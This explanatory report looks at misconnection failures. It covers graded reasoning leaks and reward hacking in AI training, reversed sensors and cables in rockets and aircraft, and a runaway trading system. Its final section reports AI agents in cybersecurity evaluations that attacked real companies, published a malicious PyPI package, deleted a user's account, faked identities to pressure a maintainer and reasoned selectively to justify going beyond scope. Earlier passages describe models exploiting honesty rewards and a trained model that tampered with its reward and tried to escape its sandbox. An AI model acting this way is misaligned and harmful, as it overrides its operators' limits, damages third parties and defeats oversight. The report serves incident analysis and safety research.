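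Redwood Research estimates that one person would have needed a few hours to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of weeks to build a process that caught such errors fairly reliably before training. These are outsiders' guesses, and there may be no representative sample of environments to audit before the first production run. That difficulty doesn't excuse the Mythos Preview leak, since two earlier models had already trained with the same error.

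According to its risk assessment, Anthropic also examined environments before training for exploitable scoring rules and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, and it monitored the model's behavior during training. In one test, the monitoring caught about 90% of a set of known ways to cheat. These checks covered the task and the model's behavior, but not what the grader received.

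In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff saw the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. They returned to an earlier checkpoint, discarding three days of training. The model's writing revealed these faults in the incentives, whereas the leaked reasoning left no comparable trace.

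OpenAI had a similar problem when it accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It found this by building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* puts the affected share at 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### The April 2026 freeze

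By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide whether each flag was right. While tracing the leaked reasoning, engineers found other problems that had built up in messy code.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and wrote an agreed specification that every reward and environment now has to follow. It also added technical measures to make accidental training on the reasoning less likely. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it during the freeze. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

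A common specification deals with the weakness that Redwood suspected. If 50 teams each write their own code for passing a transcript to a grader, any of them could make the mistake. Requiring one format that leaves the reasoning out means there is only one place to check, although an error there would affect every environment at once.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. It describes the problems as ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, and an environment that permits it is often misspecified. A task that nobody can solve may just be broken. Only some of the misconfigurations would be wiring errors, and Anthropic doesn't break the figure down, so it can't be used as a rate of wiring errors in AI training.

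The figure is not a firm upper limit, either. Anthropic admits that some flawed environments get past its detection, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left bad environments in training for longer. The figure also counts environments, whereas the 8% counts episodes. One faulty environment with a million episodes matters more than ten with a thousand each, so the two percentages can't be compared or added.

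The harm that Anthropic has demonstrated comes mostly from other defects. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments, chosen because models had cheated or could have cheated in them. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked simulated infrastructure and tampered with its own reward. This result is serious and a good reason for the freeze. But the experiment doesn't measure the effect of wrong connections, because the environments were selected for being exploitable.

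### The goblin reward

OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins unusually often in late 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that encouraged a playful, nerdy style, which the company used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI connected the reward as it intended, applying it only to episodes with the Nerdy instructions.

In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. Responses to users who had picked this personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

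The other third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy setting. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only episodes with the instructions could earn the reward. OpenAI says the habit also spread because it reused model outputs that mentioned goblins as examples for later training, which made later models even more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

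OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training examples. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so its output mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4's, although the model was never released with that personality.

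The swap test has no connection to restore here, because the existing one was already the intended one. Within the Nerdy setting, the failure is best described as misspecification, since OpenAI wanted playful language but used a reward that overvalued one kind of it. The grader could also be at fault, if its instructions described the style well but it still scored mentions of goblins too highly. OpenAI has not published enough about how the reward worked to decide between these explanations, but neither requires a wrong connection.

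The spread to ordinary conversations looks like unwanted generalization, because the model carried a habit it learned in one setting into others where nobody had rewarded it. But unlike the reward in the coin game, which was correct, this reward favored goblins. A learning method that confined habits to the setting where they were learned would have protected ordinary users, but not those who had chosen Nerdy. Correcting the reward would have protected both groups. Misspecification is therefore the better label for the case as a whole, though generalization explains why the habit reached so many people.

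Only the reused outputs might still be a wiring error. If OpenAI meant to keep Nerdy outputs out of the training examples for its general models and they got in anyway, somebody connected the wrong data to the right training process. If the company reused them on purpose and didn't notice the goblins, the data went where the company intended. OpenAI doesn't say which happened, so a strict count should exclude the goblin case.

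## Reversed cables, swapped sensors and mismatched units

Errors similar to the sign error in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment have also occurred in rockets and aircraft. The rocket and aircraft cases are some of the clearest wiring errors on record, because the controllers follow fixed rules and investigators usually publish how the mistake got past inspection.

### The mathematics of a reversed loop

Suppose a rocket's controller measures how far the rocket has turned from its course, and turns it back at a speed proportional to the deviation. If x is the deviation in degrees and k is the strength of the response, then

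dx/dt = −kx

and a deviation that starts at x<sub>0</sub> shrinks to x<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−kt</sup> after t seconds. If a technician connects the sensor or the steering backward, the controller does the same calculation but turns the rocket further off course. The equation becomes

dx/dt = +kx

and the deviation grows to x<sub>0</sub>e<sup>kt</sup>. With k = 0.5 per second, it grows about 148-fold in ten seconds.

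| Strength of response (k, per second) | 1° deviation after 10 s, correct connection | 1° deviation after 10 s, reversed connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08° | 12° |
| 0.5 | 0.007° | 148° |
| 1 | 0.00005° | 22,026° |

The largest figures are unrealistic, because a real rocket's engines have a limited swivel range and the rocket would break up long before it turned that far. But with the connection reversed, a stronger controller does fail faster. A deviation grows from 0.1° to 20° in 10.6 seconds if k is 0.5, and in 5.3 seconds if k is 1. Improving the component makes the accident worse, as more accurate ratings would have done in the GPT-2 experiment.

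Two reversals in the same loop cancel out. If a technician later finds and corrects only one of them, the repair creates the fault.

### Two rockets

On 2 July 2013 a Russian Proton-M rocket carrying three navigation satellites veered off course as it left its pad at Baikonur, Kazakhstan, and crashed about 33 seconds after liftoff. The cause was three sensors installed upside down. They measured how fast the rocket was turning in yaw, one of the two directions in which it can tilt. According to Russian Space News (2013), the official commission repeated the mistake in an experiment and found matching marks of force on three of the six sensors from the wreck. The commission ruled out another possible cause, a liftoff signal that came 0.4 seconds early. A separate review board set up by ILS (2013), the company that sells Proton launches, agreed about the sensors.

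These sensors measured the speed of the turn and not its size. Controllers use this speed for damping, much as a shock absorber stops a car from bouncing. In a simple model,

d²x/dt² = −ax − b(dx/dt)

where a is the strength of the pull back toward the course and b is the strength of the damping. If b is fairly small, the rocket swings from side to side, and the swings shrink in proportion to e<sup>−bt/2</sup>. Turning only the speed sensors upside down changes the sign of b, so each swing is larger than the one before.

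*Russia's Proton crashes with a trio of navigation satellites* (Zak, 2013) describes a rocket that swayed from side to side as its engines swung from one extreme to the other. The engines reached their 7.5° yaw limit 7.7 seconds after liftoff, and five seconds later the rocket was beyond control.

The mistake had been in the rocket since November 2011. The mounting plate had two five-millimeter pins to guide each sensor into place, but a technician could force a sensor on without fitting the pins into their holes and still fasten it securely. Each sensor had an arrow, but the plate had no matching arrow. The color-coded cables reached the correct sockets whichever way the sensor was mounted. The technician, a supervisor and a quality inspector all signed the assembly log.

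Electrical checks did not detect the error because every circuit worked. This kind of sensor reads almost zero on a stationary rocket whichever way up it is, so only turning the sensor would have revealed the error.

The rocket had three yaw sensors and could outvote a faulty one, but this didn't help either. A technician who misunderstands how to fit one sensor will probably fit the next two the same way. If each sensor instead had an independent 1% chance of being upside down, two or more would be wrong in only about 3 rockets in 10,000.

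This is a wiring error under the swap test, because any controller built to the same rule would have steered the rocket into the ground. The pitch sensors, which were mounted correctly on the same platform, caused no trouble.

On flight VV17 of the European rocket Vega, in November 2020, the commands were reversed rather than the readings. The first three stages worked, but the fourth began to tumble just after its engine ignited, eight minutes into the flight. The rocket fell back to Earth with a French research satellite and a Spanish Earth observation satellite. The Spanish project had cost about €200 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *Arianespace traces cause of Vega launch failure to ‘human error’*.

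Two actuators swivel the nozzle on each of Vega's upper stages, as ESA's *Mechanical engineers helping steer Vega’s course* (2012) explains. The independent commission found that wrong routing and connection of the fourth stage's actuator cables had inverted the steering commands. An assembler could do this by reversing each actuator's connection or by swapping the two actuators' cables, and the published findings fit either mistake. A swap sounds milder but isn't. If x and y are the deviations in two perpendicular directions, each now gets the correction meant for the other:

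dx/dt = −ky and dy/dt = −kx

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d(x − y)/dt = +k(x − y). The difference between the two deviations therefore grows at the same rate as a deviation in a fully reversed loop.

The day after the launch, Arianespace, the company that manages Vega launches, called the inverted cables a human error. ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020) gives the commission's more useful account, in which a misleading assembly procedure led someone to invert the connections. Later checks and tests missed the inversion because the prescribed checks did not match the requirements. Replacing the assembler would not have corrected the procedure. The commission therefore asked for extra inspections and tests on the next two Vega rockets, which were already wholly or partly built.

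### An airliner with reversed ailerons

On 11 November 2018, an Air Astana Embraer 190 took off from Alverca, near Lisbon, on its first flight after heavy maintenance. Its ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that roll an aircraft left or right, moved the wrong way. FlightGlobal reported that at one point the aircraft rolled more than 90° left while the control wheel was turned hard right.

The autopilot would not engage, so the pilots acted as the controller. According to *E190, manoeuvring, northeast of Lisbon Portugal 2018*, they switched to a simpler mode in which the control surfaces moved in direct proportion to their inputs. They then compared the movements that passengers could see on the wings with the captain's commands and realized that the ailerons were behaving erratically. They used as little roll control as possible, which reduced k in the equation. They landed at Beja on their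 third attempt after almost two hours in the air. One person had minor injuries, and the aircraft was beyond economic repair.

The maintenance company, OGMA, had been rerouting the aileron cables, following a bulletin from Embraer. Technicians disconnected both cables in each wing, and staff without relevant experience temporarily put them back in reversed positions. Experienced colleagues later fitted new cables the same way. The bulletin required an aileron test at that point, but the aircraft had no electrical power, so they postponed it.

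When the power came back, the test produced a warning that the flight controls were not ready for flight. OGMA's staff spent 11 days trying to clear it, with help from Embraer. Investigators later established that reversed cables alone would not have triggered the warning, so the staff were probably looking for a different fault. The ailerons moved during several of these attempts, but nobody noticed that they were moving the wrong way. The pilots also missed it in their checks before takeoff.

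OGMA's procedures also required an independent inspection, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed understood its purpose. FlightGlobal reports that OGMA objected that the investigators' conclusions put a disproportionate share of the responsibility on the maintenance work. The investigators also faulted Embraer. Their list of contributing factors, which Aerossurance's *ERJ-190 Flying Control Rigging Error* reproduces, includes a design that made it possible to install the cables backward and manuals that showed the cable routes inaccurately.

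Another crew with the same cables would also have lost control unless it had caught the reversal on the ground. Many specialists missed the reversal over 11 days, so the failure seems close to a pure wiring error, although a more thorough check by the pilots would have prevented the flight.

### Pounds and newtons

A connection can also run in the right direction but use the wrong units. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, when the spacecraft passed too close to Mars. During the nine-month journey, it had regularly fired small thrusters to remove momentum built up in its flywheels. Ground software calculated the push from each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). A pound of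 force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

If a firing gives the 629-kilogram spacecraft a push of 1 pound-second, its speed changes by 7.1 millimeters per second. The navigation software treats the push as 1 newton-second and calculates a change of 1.6 millimeters per second. Ignoring gravity, that difference alone puts the spacecraft about 47 kilometers from its calculated position after 100 days. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. After the last course correction, they expected the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometers above Mars, but it came within about 57 kilometers, and it could not survive below 80.

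A feedback loop would tolerate a scale error of this size much better than a reversal. Dividing k = 0.5 by 4.45 gives 0.11, and a 1° deviation still shrinks to about 0.3° in ten seconds. But the navigators had poor feedback, because radio tracking measured the spacecraft's speed only along the line from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line.

The navigators had some warning. File format errors kept them from using the thruster files for the first four months. They started using the files in April 1999 and within a week could see that something was underestimating the firings. Calculations based only on the spacecraft's speed along the line from Earth also kept giving a path closer to Mars than the other calculations did. The team discussed these discrepancies by e-mail instead of formally reporting them, and never resolved them. The spacecraft had also been sending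 back its own calculations of each change in velocity, in the correct units, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. An early comparison might have revealed the mistake.

The investigation board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software end to end. In a safety message from NASA (2009), Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory blamed "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end and find it".

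It is debatable whether this was a wiring error. The software that wrote the file broke its own specification, so considered alone it had a bug. But if the component is only the part that makes decisions, then it was the navigation software, and this was a wiring error, because that software correctly processed the numbers it received but they were not in the units the builders had specified.

### Old trading code at Knight Capital

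Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To join a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new code for the router and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. The flag had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight no longer used and meant to delete. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, so the flag still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

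Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the order. Knight stopped using it in 2003, moved the counting to another part of the program in 2005, and did not test Power Peg again. When Power Peg ran again in 2012, it kept sending orders and did not stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of almost 19,000 per order.

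Seven servers received the same kind of orders with the same flag and handled them correctly, which gave this case a natural swap test. Restoring the intended connection on the eighth server would have prevented the harm. An older version of Power Peg that still counted shares would also have prevented the harm, or at least kept it small. The wrong connection and the broken code were therefore joint causes.

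Knight's engineers misdiagnosed the fault and made the losses worse. Removing recent code is a sensible first response when that code is faulty, but they removed it from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 in a clearer case of a wiring error. After a weekend disaster recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate prices when the market opened on Monday. Any other pricing program would have done much the same with that data. Knight restricted the system's operation and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only the specific problem that had occurred.

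### Ariane 501 and the 737 MAX

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces this to a navigation unit that engineers had reused from Ariane 4 with almost no changes. The unit kept running its pre-launch alignment calculation for about 40 seconds after liftoff. Ariane 4 had needed this feature in case of a late pause in the countdown, but Ariane 5 did not.

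One number in this calculation depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, which built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. The number exceeded 32,767, the largest value that could fit in the 16 bits reserved for it. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier. As on Proton, redundancy didn't help because every copy had the same fault.

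The Inquiry Board seems right to attribute the loss of Ariane 5 to errors in specification and design. Engineers attached the inertial reference unit to the rocket they intended, so its failure wasn't a wiring error, even though the same unit had worked on Ariane 4. Its designers had identified seven numbers that might overflow but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. A unit with all seven protected would have survived this flight. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

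One step did involve a bad connection. After the active unit failed, it sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. Correcting this step alone would not have saved the rocket, because both units had shut down, and the Inquiry Board considered the loss inevitable from then on.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, are easier to classify because neither was caused by a wrong connection. In both, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but Boeing had designed MCAS to use only one at a time. The intended connection was already in place on both aircraft, so the swap test has nothing to restore, and the design itself had to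 change.

### Physical safeguards and tests

A keyed connector has a shape that fits only one way. Proton's pins were a weak version of this because a technician could override them by force. The commission ordered a redesign of the sensors and their platform to make wrong installation impossible, and it also required photographs and video of the work. Under European aircraft certification guidance, wrong assembly that would endanger an aircraft should be mechanically impossible at every point where someone might reasonably take the system apart. The Embraer's aileron cables did not meet this standard. After the accident, Embraer revised its bulletin so that technicians no longer had to remove both cables at the same time and could use the one still in place to see where the other belongs.

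Keyed connectors can prevent only physical misconnections. They could not have kept values in pound-seconds out of a file meant for newton-seconds, or stopped a flag from reaching old code.

A direction-of-movement test applies a known input and checks which way the output moves. For example, someone turns the control wheel right and confirms that the right aileron goes up and the left one goes down. The test needs little precision because only the direction matters, but the tester has to know the correct direction and look for it. The staff at OGMA saw the ailerons move many times without noticing that they were reversed. Embraer has since developed a maintenance screen that compares the positions of the wheel and ailerons, so the result depends less on what a technician notices.

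Neither safeguard would have saved Ariane 501, whose cables were correct. Preventing the failure required an end-to-end trial, with the real equipment running together on realistic data. Engineers had run many simulated flights of Ariane 5, but with software standing in for the navigation units. They left the real units out because they considered them already proven and because their test electronics could not imitate the sensors precisely enough. The Inquiry Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it would have been better to include the units, even with less precision. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, it failed just as it had in flight.

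Rough tests are even more useful for wiring errors, which tend to be large. A test accurate to within 20% is too imprecise for tuning a guidance system, but it would easily detect a reversed sign or an error by a factor of 4.45.

Even a perfect trial covers only the copy tested. Knight could have tested its new code on any of seven servers and learned nothing about the eighth, which didn't have it. The SEC thought a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have caught the omission. It also pointed out that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a check would have caught the runaway orders even if nobody knew that Power Peg still existed.

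## AI agents placed in the wrong environment

Before AI companies release a model, they test how well it can carry out cyberattacks. A common exercise is "capture the flag", in which an agent must break into a machine on a private network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The company under attack is fictional, so nobody is harmed as long as the network is sealed. If the network connects to the open internet, the agent can use the same commands against real companies.

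Between January and July 2026, a misconfiguration gave four of Anthropic's Claude models internet access during cybersecurity evaluations, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without it. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the access resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about it, so it was a wiring error rather than an accepted risk. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag they were asked to find.

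### Four incidents in seven runs

The seven runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. It failed against the intended target, searched more widely, and found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in all four runs, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted a user's account.

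Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because it expected the fictional company to install the package from there. It succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. Even so, the model got into one vendor's live database.

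A test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. While looking for alternatives, the model scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's system and downloaded files. It stopped after recognizing that the company was real.

The remaining run, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also took control of a third party's machine, changed its settings, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its text allowance.

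The model issued the command correctly, but a second wiring error, a misconfiguration in Anthropic's testing software, kept it from having any effect.

### The searches

Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a test environment. Within a day it had found three incidents, covering six runs, among 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed anything.

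The search missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August, including the one with the January incident, while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

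Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Many of those runs may have had no open path, so in the notation used earlier for PocketOS, this figure is closer to p × q, the chance that a dangerous connection exists and the model misuses it, than to q, the chance that the model misuses a connection that is open. The larger search is even less useful for estimating q, because it covered a great deal of work in which nobody had asked for an attack.

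### The first diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had been told to capture a flag and wrongly assured that they were offline, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were part of the exercise. Realistic details are normal in such exercises and do not prove that a target is real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

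This is close to calling the incidents pure wiring errors. The first half of the swap test, restoring the intended connection, supports that claim well, because the models used a path that was already open and would have had no route to a real company if the network had been sealed. There is less evidence on the other half, whether a different model in the same position would have done the same, because in July Anthropic had results from only three models in three different exercises.

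Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised the diagnosis and found two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because its main evidence was what they had written about their beliefs. The new diagnosis is more credible than the old one because it shifts blame from a supplier's settings to Anthropic's own products.

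### Restarting the runs with altered clues

To test what had caused the attacks, Anthropic cut the transcripts at chosen points, changed what the model had just seen, and had it continue from there many times. In tests that ran for several steps, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems.

In one test, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading the package. The model noted that its target might be real in about 11% of restarts with the transcript unaltered, and in about 88% when Anthropic added stronger signs of a real system, such as details of security certificates. But it went ahead in about 45% of restarts in both cases. If it had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, casting doubt on that belief should have made it attack less often.

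The belief still affected the model's behavior in the extreme case. When the altered transcript explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, it never stopped. It stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. In July Anthropic had thought that clear limits in the instructions would probably have prevented the incidents. This experiment casts some doubt on that, since instructions come at the start of a run and this run had nearly 1,900 actions. However, the model was already acting harmfully when it read the reminder, and a rule given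 at the start might have kept it from beginning.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run by itself, and they classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates how biased the model's reasoning was, because the copies didn't see the preceding context, which included the false statement that there was no internet. Some of the gap may be due to the model trusting its instructions.

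The false instruction was there throughout the run, so it can't explain how the model's answers changed. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which it said they might peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to the upload. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. Over the same period, the evidence that the internet was real grew. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity, but regards those results as only weakly suggestive.

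Opus 4.7 had a different fault. When Anthropic asked whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorization, it also answered yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then restarted the run with various additions:

| Added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Share of restarts in which it acted on the real company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
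| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof did not change its behavior. It had no rule about which companies it could attack, and it did not check. The test's designers could have supplied that rule in one sentence. A careful human tester would have asked before attacking a business that happened to share the target's name.

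The experiments also make July's example less reassuring. When the internal research model was restarted from the point where it had recognized the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of restarts. If each further ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping would reach 50% after about 120 actions. If the decisions were strongly correlated, the model might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

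This model quit much more readily when it had a way to do so. Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken, and gave it a command for this. In every restart from the point where it found its target gone, it then quit within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, so a working command would very likely have prevented that incident too, even with the internet open. Of the four incidents, the one in January comes closest to a pure wiring error, although a more careful model would have stopped attacking when it couldn't quit.

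### The same position with a different model

Anthropic carried out the other half of the swap test by handing three of the transcripts to other models just before the harmful step and seeing whether they took it. These are approximate shares of restarts in which the model held back on its next turn:

| Transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
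| Research model and its target's neighbors | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | 17% | just under 50% | 82% |

Replacing the model usually helped, but not always. In the research model's position, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. A single turn is also a weak test, because each replacement inherited hours of another model's work and might have behaved differently if it had done that work itself.

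Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, and had each model attempt it from the beginning. It then counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

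The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than some older models. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, although both had attacked real systems. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking, because it depends on details of the automated auditor, the model that plays the environment and tries to provoke bad behavior. This provocation probably also makes all the rates higher than in a fixed environment.

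A more basic difficulty is that the environment was simulated. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so they might do so less often on a real network. They might also do so just as often if they misread real networks as readily as Mythos 5 did.

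Even with these caveats, the results suggest that the model and its environment jointly caused the attacks. In the swap test, H(c, w*) is near zero because the model cannot reach a real company from a sealed network, and H(c′, w) is lower than the original rate because most replacement models attacked less often. Replacing Mythos 5 with either of the two newer models would have removed about three-fifths of the severe runs in the simulation, but about three in ten runs would still have been severe. That rate is far too high for a network that someone might have connected to the internet by mistake.

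Mythos 5 passed Anthropic's tests before release, so it met its specification as this report uses the term. Those tests did not include a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A model can therefore count as a working component and still contribute to the harm when a wrong connection puts it in untested conditions.

Changes in training can also alter this conduct. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, for instance by accepting that a blocked task is impossible. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company had left out early exercises of this kind, partly because it feared they made the model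 lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

Other misconfigurations may explain some of Mythos 5's habits. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes were computer-use tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. But the habit became rarer during training, which suggests that training didn't consistently reward it. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

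The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that all four incidents happened in environments from the same supplier, and calls them a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The common supplier explains where the incidents occurred but not why models in the same position behave so differently. Anthropic's own summary attributes the incidents to both a configuration error in the outermost layer and a second failure in the models, which the error exposed.

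*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, still reflects the July view that misconfigured test environments were the cause. The entry dates from 1 September, eight days before Anthropic published its second diagnosis, so anyone counting causes from it would miss the models' contribution.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. It does not appear to have published any findings yet. Until it does, the best outside evidence about Mythos 5 comes from a different incident.

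### Internet access given on purpose

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing seven models on two simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs.

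In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

AISI chose to give the agents open internet access, so the access was not a wiring error. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents not to use the internet against people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

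In a number of runs, however, misconfigured prompts led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. This gave a working agent false information about its task, much as Anthropic's instructions gave its models false information about the network. Correcting the prompts would probably have helped, because nearly impossible tasks seem to make models more likely to break rules. It would not have prevented all the misbehavior, since in some runs the agent misbehaved even with the instructions it needed.

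Unlike Anthropic's incidents, AISI's test also allows a comparison of models that all had real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

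If the choice of model made no difference, the chance that at least nine of the ten runs would be Mythos 5's is about 1 in 3,000. That calculation assumes independent runs, but these weren't entirely independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The misconfigured prompts may also have affected some models more than others. Still, the difference is large, and the internet was real, so dismissing it as a simulation would have been a mistake for any of these models.

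AISI's researchers then ran their own version of the restart experiments, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a run becomes too long to keep in full, the agent writes a summary of its progress. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They used a simulator for the rest of the environment.

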